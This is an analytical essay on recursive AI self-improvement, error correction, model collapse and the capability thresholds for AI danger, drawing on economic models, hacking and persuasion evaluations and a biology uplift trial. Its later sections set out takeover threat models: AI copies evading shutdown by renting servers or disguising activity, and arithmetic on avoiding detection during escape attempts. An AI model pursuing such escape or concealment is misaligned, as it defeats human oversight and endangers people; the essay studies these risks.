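| System | What changed | What judged it | What stayed fixed | Measured gain | Improved itself or another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's parameters | Results of games under the rules of Go | Search, network design and training procedure | From random play to 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Itself |
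| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including code for training Gemini | Scoring code written by users | The goals, scoring code and language models | 48 multiplications instead of 49; Gemini's training time down 1% | Mostly other programs; indirectly its successor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Coding tests | Language models, tests and rules for the archive | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot | Itself |
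| Recursa | Its instructions, skills and notes | Another language model, using written criteria | Language model and surrounding software | 30% to 55% and 35% to 46% on held-out legal tasks | Itself |
| Alignment agents, August 2026 | Small models' parameters | Several benchmarks, then a held-out benchmark and Petri | The agents, benchmarks and rules | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Another model |
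| Weak-teacher agents, April 2026 | Methods for training a stronger student | One score, with people looking for cheating | The agents, the teacher and the score | 0.23 to 0.97 on chat tasks; no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Another model |
| Kitchen robot | The robot's skills and vision models | Physical tests in simulation | The tests and other surrounding software, apart from 113 repairs by people | 57 accepted changes; 0 of 486 fridge attempts succeeded | Another system |

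## Do the remaining errors bring improvement to a halt?

The kitchen robot never finished its main job, partly because the job had about fifteen steps and failing any one of them spoiled the attempt. A self-improving system might fail in the same way if its errors pile up faster than it can repair them. It might also avoid any fatal error and still stop improving, because each round of changes brings less improvement than the one before.

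### Small errors over many steps

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued since 2023 that language models are bound to be unreliable over long answers. Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. If each token has a chance e of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 per cent, an answer of 500 tokens would be right only 0.7 per cent of the time.

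This assumes that nobody ever repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that the model, or a test it runs, repairs a share c of the errors before they do any damage. The chance of finishing n steps with no unrepaired error is then

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

| Share of errors repaired (c) | Chance of 500 clean steps if e = 1% | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 69 |
| 90% | 61% | 690 |
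| 99% | 95% | 6,900 |

Part of LeCun's conclusion still holds, because the chance of success falls towards zero as the task gets longer unless c is exactly 1. But real tasks are finite, and each tenfold cut in unrepaired errors lets the system manage tasks about ten times as long.

The formula is too optimistic in assuming that repairs never introduce new errors, since models that revise their answers sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. But it also underestimates the chance of success by treating every unrepaired error as fatal and leaving out the possibility of starting again. A system that succeeds in 0.7 per cent of its attempts has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts. If it can test for success, it can discard the failures.

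The length of the tasks that models can complete gives some idea of how fast unrepaired errors are falling. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives this length as a few minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in November 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the most that METR's tasks can measure. If errors occur at a constant rate during a task, a model that can handle tasks six times as long makes about a sixth as many unrepaired errors per hour. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with results that are easy to score, so errors may not have fallen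 as quickly in other kinds of work.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the problem of accumulating errors long before language models existed. Early computers contained thousands of parts that failed at random, and in 1956 John von Neumann published a proof that such parts could still make up a reliable machine. His basic method was to do each operation several times and take a majority vote.

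Suppose three parts each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two parts fail or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The vote has cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent without improving any of the parts.

The device that counts the votes can also fail, and von Neumann allowed for this. If the counter gives the wrong result 1 per cent of the time, the error rate after the vote is about 3.7 per cent. Feeding the results of three such votes into a fourth reduces it to about 1.4 per cent. Further votes can't bring it below 1 per cent, because the last counter always adds its own errors. But von Neumann showed that if the counters fail less than one time in six, voting can keep errors from accumulating, holding the error rate at a fixed level below a half however long the machine runs.

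The method depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose half of each part's errors occur when all three fail together, so in 5 per cent of cases they all give the same wrong answer. The vote then reduces the error rate from 10 per cent to only about 5.8 per cent, and adding more parts of the same kind cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

Copies of one language model have the same parameters, so they are likely to share many of their errors. If a model has learned the wrong order for a function's inputs, a majority vote among a thousand copies will still give the wrong order. Using different models would help only where their mistakes differ.

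### When each model learns from the last

Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that a small language model deteriorated when each new version trained on text written by the previous one. They called this model collapse. Rare words and unusual facts tend to disappear first, because a limited sample of text may not contain them, and the next version then can't learn them. Zenil's calculation of shrinking diversity describes the same process.

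A simplified example shows when fresh data prevent it. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 1,000 real measurements and then generates 1,000 imaginary people. The next model makes its estimate from those imaginary people, and so on. If individual heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the first estimate has a typical error of 0.22 centimetres. Each later model inherits the previous model's error and adds a new one of the same typical size. The errors are random and partly cancel, so after 100 generations the typical error is ten times as large (the square root of 100), and it keeps growing.

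| What each generation learns from | Typical error after 100 generations | Does the error have a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 2.2 cm | No |
| 10% new real measurements, 90% the previous model's output | 0.51 cm | Yes |
| All earlier data, including the original measurements, plus the previous model's output | 0.28 cm | Yes |

The third row may be surprising because no new real data arrive after the first generation. But each new batch is a smaller share of the growing collection, so its error matters less and less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this point in 2024, and in their experiments collapse did not occur when they added new generated data to the old data instead of replacing it. Shumailov and colleagues found much less deterioration when they kept 10 per cent of the original text in the mix.

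Fresh data don't eliminate the errors, though, and the models in the example never get better than the first. To improve, a system needs some way to tell good output from bad. AlphaGo Zero could improve by training only on its own games because the rules of Go determine who has won. Training a model on its own output is risky mainly when nothing outside the model corrects it.

### A series of shrinking gains

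A system that keeps its errors under control may still run out of useful changes. Suppose the first round of improvement raises ability by g points, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the gains get smaller and their total approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose a system starts 30 points below human level and gains 10 points in the first round. If r is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on. The system passes human level in the fifth round and levels off 20 points above it. If r is 0.6, the total gain is 25 points, and the system levels off 5 points below human level.

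| Ratio of each gain to the last (r) | Eventual total gain | Final position relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 below |
| 0.6 | 25 | 5 below |
| 0.7 | 33 | 3 above |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 above |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 above |

In every row the improvement fizzles out. Whether it does so above or below human level depends on the starting point, the first gain and r, and a small error in measuring r could reverse the answer. (The points have to measure real ability, since a score can rise while quality falls.)

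Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. This happens if the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth is a quarter, and so on. With a first gain of 10 points, the system would pass human level in the eleventh round. Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to show that improvement will stop, let alone at what level.

### Programs that ran out of steam

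The best historical evidence that improvement would stop early comes from decades of learning programs that, according to Hall (2007) in *Self-improving AI*, began well and then stalled at a disappointing level. Hall describes the "bootstrap fallacy" as a dictum based on this record. The programs that came closest to succeeding were AM, which searched for mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko. Both built new structures from what their searches found, but every new structure could combine with all the others, so the number of possibilities to search kept growing.

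Critics also argued more generally that any learner fast enough to be useful is narrow enough to get stuck. A learner has to favour some explanations over others, or it can't generalise from a few examples. The stronger this bias, the faster it learns, but the fewer problems the bias fits. A bias weak enough to suit a wide range of problems makes learning too slow to be useful.

Hall accepted that the record favoured the critics but doubted that it applied to every possible machine. Evolution also searches and builds, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. He found the scientific community a more convincing counterexample. A scientist can spend a career defending a mistaken theory, but other scientists start from different assumptions, and eventually some of them find a better theory. He argued that if people can build a machine as able as a human researcher,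 they can build a community of such machines.

This reply works only if the machines differ, and von Neumann's vote has the same condition for much the same reason. A thousand copies of one model may all defend the same mistaken theory. The agents that Anthropic used in April 2026 had this problem to some extent, since they soon settled on similar ideas unless each started with a different suggestion.

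Hall didn't expect a sudden takeoff, because he thought the machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction now looks wrong, because programming is one of the things language models do best.

### Does science show that progress stalls?

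François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, drew almost the opposite lesson from science. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation can build on the last. He expected that a self-improving AI's intelligence would likewise "stagnate soon enough, rather than explode".

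He returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks. For example, he said, a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and scientists need longer training as knowledge in their field grows. He concluded that self-improving systems tend in practice to progress at a steady rate or along an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

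Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered François Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. He thought recent science might be slow because of human bureaucracy and because every new scientist has to learn from nothing, whereas a machine could copy another machine's knowledge.

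World output is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. It grew alongside the number of workers and the stock of machinery, so it doesn't show what a system could do with fixed resources. Yudkowsky also conceded a good deal to Chollet, guessing that progress might speed up only fiftyfold if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments. Bottlenecks would then remove 95 per cent of the extra speed, but the acceleration would still be enormous.

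Yudkowsky's most useful objection applies even if Chollet is right. He calls it a fallacy to reason that something is "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova has a finite temperature, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Physical limits will certainly stop self-improvement at some point, but that point may not be below human level.

Even linear progress would not have that effect. In the earlier example, a system gaining a steady 10 points per round would match humans after three rounds and surpass them in the fourth. Chollet's claim that progress is linear is different from his prediction that it will stagnate, and only stagnation at a low enough level would support the sceptical argument.

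### Improvement with losses

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a more recent version of Chollet's case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He grants that AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. He writes that an explosion would require a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each improvement leads to a larger one, and no friction builds up. He expects models to become central to building new ones, but he thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions and leave progress closer to linear than exponential.

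One source of friction is that agents are good at raising a single number, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. A lower training penalty doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to people. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The experiments in the previous section partly support this, since the gains Anthropic's agents made generalised only when the agents worked on several benchmarks at once. Better evaluators may therefore reduce this friction.

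Lambert also expects little benefit from adding more and more agents. A researcher can find useful work for three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 separate tasks every day. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If only a share s of a job can be sped up, the whole job can never run more than 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. For example, speeding up 90 per cent of the work without limit makes the whole job at most ten times as fast.

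Anthropic's figures for its own staff show this friction. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Anthropic calls its code-review bottleneck a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

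This bottleneck is partly a choice, however. An agent that works for 20 per cent of a session could do up to five times as much if it never had to wait, and a company in a hurry might stop making it wait. People would then check the work less closely, and mistakes would be more likely to get through.

The last source of friction is money and politics. People decide which projects get computers, and they are unlikely to let an AI system use billions of dollars' worth of them as it likes. Lambert considers this a modest obstacle. The obstacle may be larger outside the laboratories, where local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

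Lambert is sceptical about an explosion, but he thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers. His argument is about the speed and shape of progress. The frictions he describes do not imply that progress will stop below human level, and he doesn't claim that they do.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Frictions like these lower r, the ratio of each gain to the last. Economists have tried to measure something very close to r. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

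They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Their feedback loop has three links.

1. A more capable model makes research more productive.
2. More productive research finds more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to reach a given ability.
3. More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable.

The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For the second link, Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, because research effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

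The first link is the least certain. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain over those 16 points, which gives about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

One extra point of ability therefore leads to about 9 per cent more research effort. That makes algorithms about 9 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly 0.6 points of ability. Those 0.6 points lead to a further 0.36, and so on. This is the shrinking series again, with r at about 0.6, so each original point eventually becomes about 2.5. For the series not to shrink, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

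On these figures the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration, but progress would not necessarily stop. The series describes the effects of a single push, and researchers and new computers keep adding more. Even with people and computers held constant, Cunningham and colleagues' model predicts that growth below the threshold continues, but slower than exponentially.

The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent also depends on uncertain estimates. The self-reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point raised research productivity by only about 4 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the second link would be about twice as strong and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a 9 per cent gain would be enough.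 The first link is probably getting stronger too. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

#### Growth spurts

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then slow down. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55. Making it infinitely efficient reduces the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. A process can also approach a natural limit. If a chip spends half its time on useful calculation, better code can at most double its output.

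Experiments may be the main bottleneck, since an idea is of little use until someone has tested it. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. Some algorithms also only help at large scale. In an extreme case, a laboratory might discover excellent methods but have to wait years for enough computers to use them.

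The acceleration might also be confined to narrow abilities. AI could get much better at designing algorithms, which are fairly easy to test, without getting much better at work whose quality is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, although the resulting discoveries could later help with everything else.

Other economists give bottlenecks less weight. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models how higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as automation advanced quickly enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which Lambert doubts.

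In a note for METR, two members of Cunningham's team list most of these reasons why an acceleration might fade. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories' own figures show

The most widely reported measure of automation at an AI laboratory is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure in September, up from under 1 per cent in February by the company's own account. This share doesn't show how much faster the whole company is moving. By Amdahl's law, if that 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger.

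From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to try to measure directly how AI use affected the company's pace. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

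If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is less than a doubling, although the interval includes one. The effect on individual employees seems to be much larger. In informal polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Some of this difference may be exaggeration, but bottlenecks would produce a similar gap between how fast people work and how fast the models improve.

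The measurement has serious weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the general improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could accelerate further.

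If Anthropic's pace had risen to 1.7 times its old level and stayed there, its models would be improving faster, but at a steady rate. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the pace would have to keep rising even if the company stopped adding people and computers, and Anthropic has not run that experiment. But when a company's models are improving faster than a year ago, mainly because of those same models, their self-improvement has not come to a halt.

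According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its curves show no sign of flattening so far. This is weak evidence about the distant future, since an S-curve looks exponential near the bottom. On the standard S-curve, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90 per cent of its original percentage rate, and noisy benchmarks could easily hide the difference. The slowdown becomes obvious at half the ceiling, and by then the system may already have passed human level.

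## How capable must a flawed system be to be dangerous?

How dangerous a flawed system is depends on which abilities a particular harm requires, because no real system is equally good at everything. The same system might find security holes faster than most professionals but be unable to tell which shelf of a fridge is the top one. A single scale with human level marked on it is convenient for arithmetic, but it leaves out these differences.

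The threshold claim is that a system becomes dangerous when it has enough of an advantage in the abilities that decide a conflict or make a harm possible. Its weaknesses elsewhere matter only if they prevent the harm. For example, a burglar who can't swim is still a threat to any house he can reach by land. A commenter made this point informally in the 2010 LessWrong discussion.

If the claim is right, a system's average ability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Suppose causing a harm requires at least 50 points out of 100 in each of four abilities. A system that scores 60 in all four can cause it, but one that scores 95 in three and 20 in the fourth can't, even though its average is higher, at 76. But a low score in a necessary ability doesn't prevent the harm if the system can get that ability elsewhere, for instance by hiring a person or running another program.

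Put this way, the claim is hard to deny, because a harm can happen if nothing blocks it. People disagree about which abilities are decisive, how large an advantage is enough, and how often a weakness prevents the harm.

### Genius or numbers?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a list of decisive abilities he called "superpowers". The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter.

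| Ability | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
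| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over the world |

Most human skills are not on this list, so a system could have all six superpowers and still be very bad at driving, cooking and writing novels. It might not even need all six at first. A system that was good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked, and one that was good at hacking could steal money to pay for research.

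The superpowers are also relative to the abilities of other agents, so a system could lose one without getting any worse if people acquired better tools. Strategising is a demanding superpower because it includes recognising which plans people would detect and stop. A system that judged its own chances poorly might waste its other advantages on an attempt that was bound to fail.

Bostrom was describing a system far more intelligent than any person. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger doesn't depend on this. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do, and no more. Developing such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its developers could afterwards use the same computers to run a great many copies. The number they could run for a year is

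(computation used in training) ÷ (computation one copy uses in a year).

Karnofsky takes his estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Assuming that the system arrives around 2036, he calculates that there could be several hundred million copies of it. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

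The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If each needed ten times as much as he assumes, there would be tens of millions of copies, still far more than the number of soldiers in any army. Current models often do better on hard tasks when they use more computation, so the amount needed for a copy to perform at human level could be well above his estimate.

A hundred million copies of one model are also less capable than a hundred million different people, because if one copy can't do a necessary step, the others probably can't either. More copies can make up for slowness and bad luck, but not for an ability that every copy lacks. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for a system that fails some of the time at every task, and weakest for one that fails every time at an essential task. The argument also assumes that the copies would cooperate against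 humanity, and Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside whether they would want to.

### The level each danger requires

Accidents require the least ability, little more than access to something important. Better systems can cause more accidents, because people use them more. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000, and people give it 10,000 tasks a day. It will cause about one accident a day. If a new version is ten times as reliable and people respond by giving it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten a day.

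To be dangerous through misuse, a system has to supply something the user lacks and can't easily get from a search engine, a book or a colleague. How capable it must be depends on the user. A trained chemist with a laboratory may be missing one piece of information, and a system that supplies it can be useless at everything else and still be dangerous. A novice is missing almost everything, including skills that are hard to learn from text, so a system would have to be much more capable to help a novice do the same harm.

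An AI would need to be most capable to become one that people can't stop. It would have to obtain computers that people couldn't switch off, keep them running, and withstand whatever people did in response. Karnofsky suggests that it might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting property and servers on its behalf. It might instead stay on a company's own machines and make them appear to be doing their normal work. Either plan takes many steps, and people who noticed one step could interfere with the rest.

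### When does reliability matter?

Low reliability hardly matters if failures have few consequences for the system and it can try again. A system that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts has about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7^5). But if twenty steps must all succeed and any failure exposes the attempt, a system that completes each step 90 per cent of the time has only about a 12 per cent chance of completing all twenty (0.9^20).

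The length of the second plan matters less than the number of steps at which a failure can't be undone. If the system could retry each step once without anyone noticing, its success rate per step would rise to 99 per cent, and its chance of completing all twenty steps to 82 per cent. If it could retry seventeen of the steps as often as it liked, and only the other three had to succeed the first time, its chance would be 73 per cent.

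Most real attempts fall somewhere between free failures and fatal ones. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads somebody to stop the system for good. If the system goes on until it succeeds or somebody stops it, its chance of eventual success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

The formula holds because each attempt ends the series with a success (probability p), ends it with a permanent failure (probability (1 − p) × d), or changes nothing.

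| Chance that a failure ends the series (d) | Eventual success if 30% of attempts succeed | Eventual success if 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

A very unreliable system can therefore be dangerous if people rarely notice its failures, but it is much less dangerous if they notice one in ten. This assumes that the attempts are independent. The kitchen robot's attempts weren't independent, because some of its faults were present in every attempt.

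The three dangers fall in different parts of this table. A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails can send another when one fails, so d is close to zero. An AI trying to escape human control would face a much higher d, since people who saw a serious attempt fail would probably look for other attempts. With accidents, failures add to the danger instead of limiting it, because the failure is itself the harm. A 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in each use becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 uses.

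### Breaking into computer networks

The strongest evidence for the threshold claim comes from hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. It failed on a second simulated network, which included computers that control industrial equipment.

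A month later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute reported results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by six to three or more on the first attack nearly one time in five by chance. Its success in the second attack makes a real improvement more likely.

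A model that fails in seven attempts out of ten is far from having corrected itself almost completely, but at that rate five independent attempts would give it an 83 per cent chance of taking over the network at least once. The results also suggest that the success rate could rise quickly as the model makes fewer errors. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 30 per cent success rate would fail at 3.7 per cent of steps, and cutting that to 1.6 per cent would double its success rate.

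The test was easier than a real attack, however, because the institute gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who would then end the attack, the chance of getting through unnoticed would be about 19 per cent (0.95^32), and the older version's success rate would fall from 30 to about 6 per cent. An attacker who wanted to break into one particular company would usually fail, but one who didn't care which company it was could still expect to take over about one network in seventeen.

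The AI Security Institute concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. But the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money may be able to do more than the results show.

### Persuading people

Social manipulation is another of the superpowers Bostrom lists. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

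The models changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders did. They led ordinary people by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. After about another eight hours of studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

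The models seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This fits Karnofsky's argument, because the advantage came from quantity rather than unusual insight into people.

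The experiment also shows that an AI model can be very persuasive despite a serious flaw, in this case being an unreliable source of facts. Some of the models made far more false claims than the human persuaders did, but participants were almost completely unable to tell. A group's persuasiveness depended more on how many factual claims it made than on how many of them were accurate.

How dangerous this is depends on what the models can persuade people to do. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised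 it by about 7 pence. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Giving away 21 pence is much less serious than handing over a password. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they criticised earlier persuasion tests in which the only cost was a small sum for charity. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and the new results don't refute this. But a model may only need to equal humans to be dangerous when misused for fraud. Human fraudsters already succeed at this kind of persuasion, and a model only as good as a competent fraudster could work on thousands of people at once.

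### Working in a laboratory

Biology provides the best evidence that impressive abilities can fall short of a threshold. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not language models, while the other could also use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

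Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The models didn't significantly raise the success rate on any single task, although some had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. The work also required manual skill, and both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

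Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked, but some procedures took several days, so eight weeks left little time to start again. Failure in physical work takes up a lot of time even when nobody is trying to catch the person who fails. A hacking program can make thousands of attempts in the time it takes to grow one dish of cells.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. Only nine people completed the central tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range, from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Many people in that group got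 further than they otherwise would have, then failed at a later step.

These models are now more than a year old, and later ones may give better advice. The trial also tested novices, who would find it hard to recognise a wrong suggestion, so it provides little evidence of how much a model could help a trained biologist.

### Does capability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more general objection to the threshold claim. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. They argue that AI should be compared with people who also have AI, and they doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than those people.

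"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI systems will keep getting more capable indefinitely. It proposes to stop capable systems from acquiring too much power by giving each one only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing "circuit breakers" that halt it when something goes wrong. It also argues that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at minor ones. It gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

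This objection applies mainly to an AI that people can't stop, because a system with no money, machines or weapons can do little to resist. It applies less to accidents. Trials in minor roles will reveal common faults, but a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million tasks. The objection hardly applies to misuse, since the user already has access to the world and can give it to the system.

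Even for an AI that people can't stop, the objection assumes that a system can only get power if people give it. A system that is good at hacking might take power without permission. In 2026, AI agents that were far from flawless breached the computer systems of real organisations.

#### Defenders have AI too

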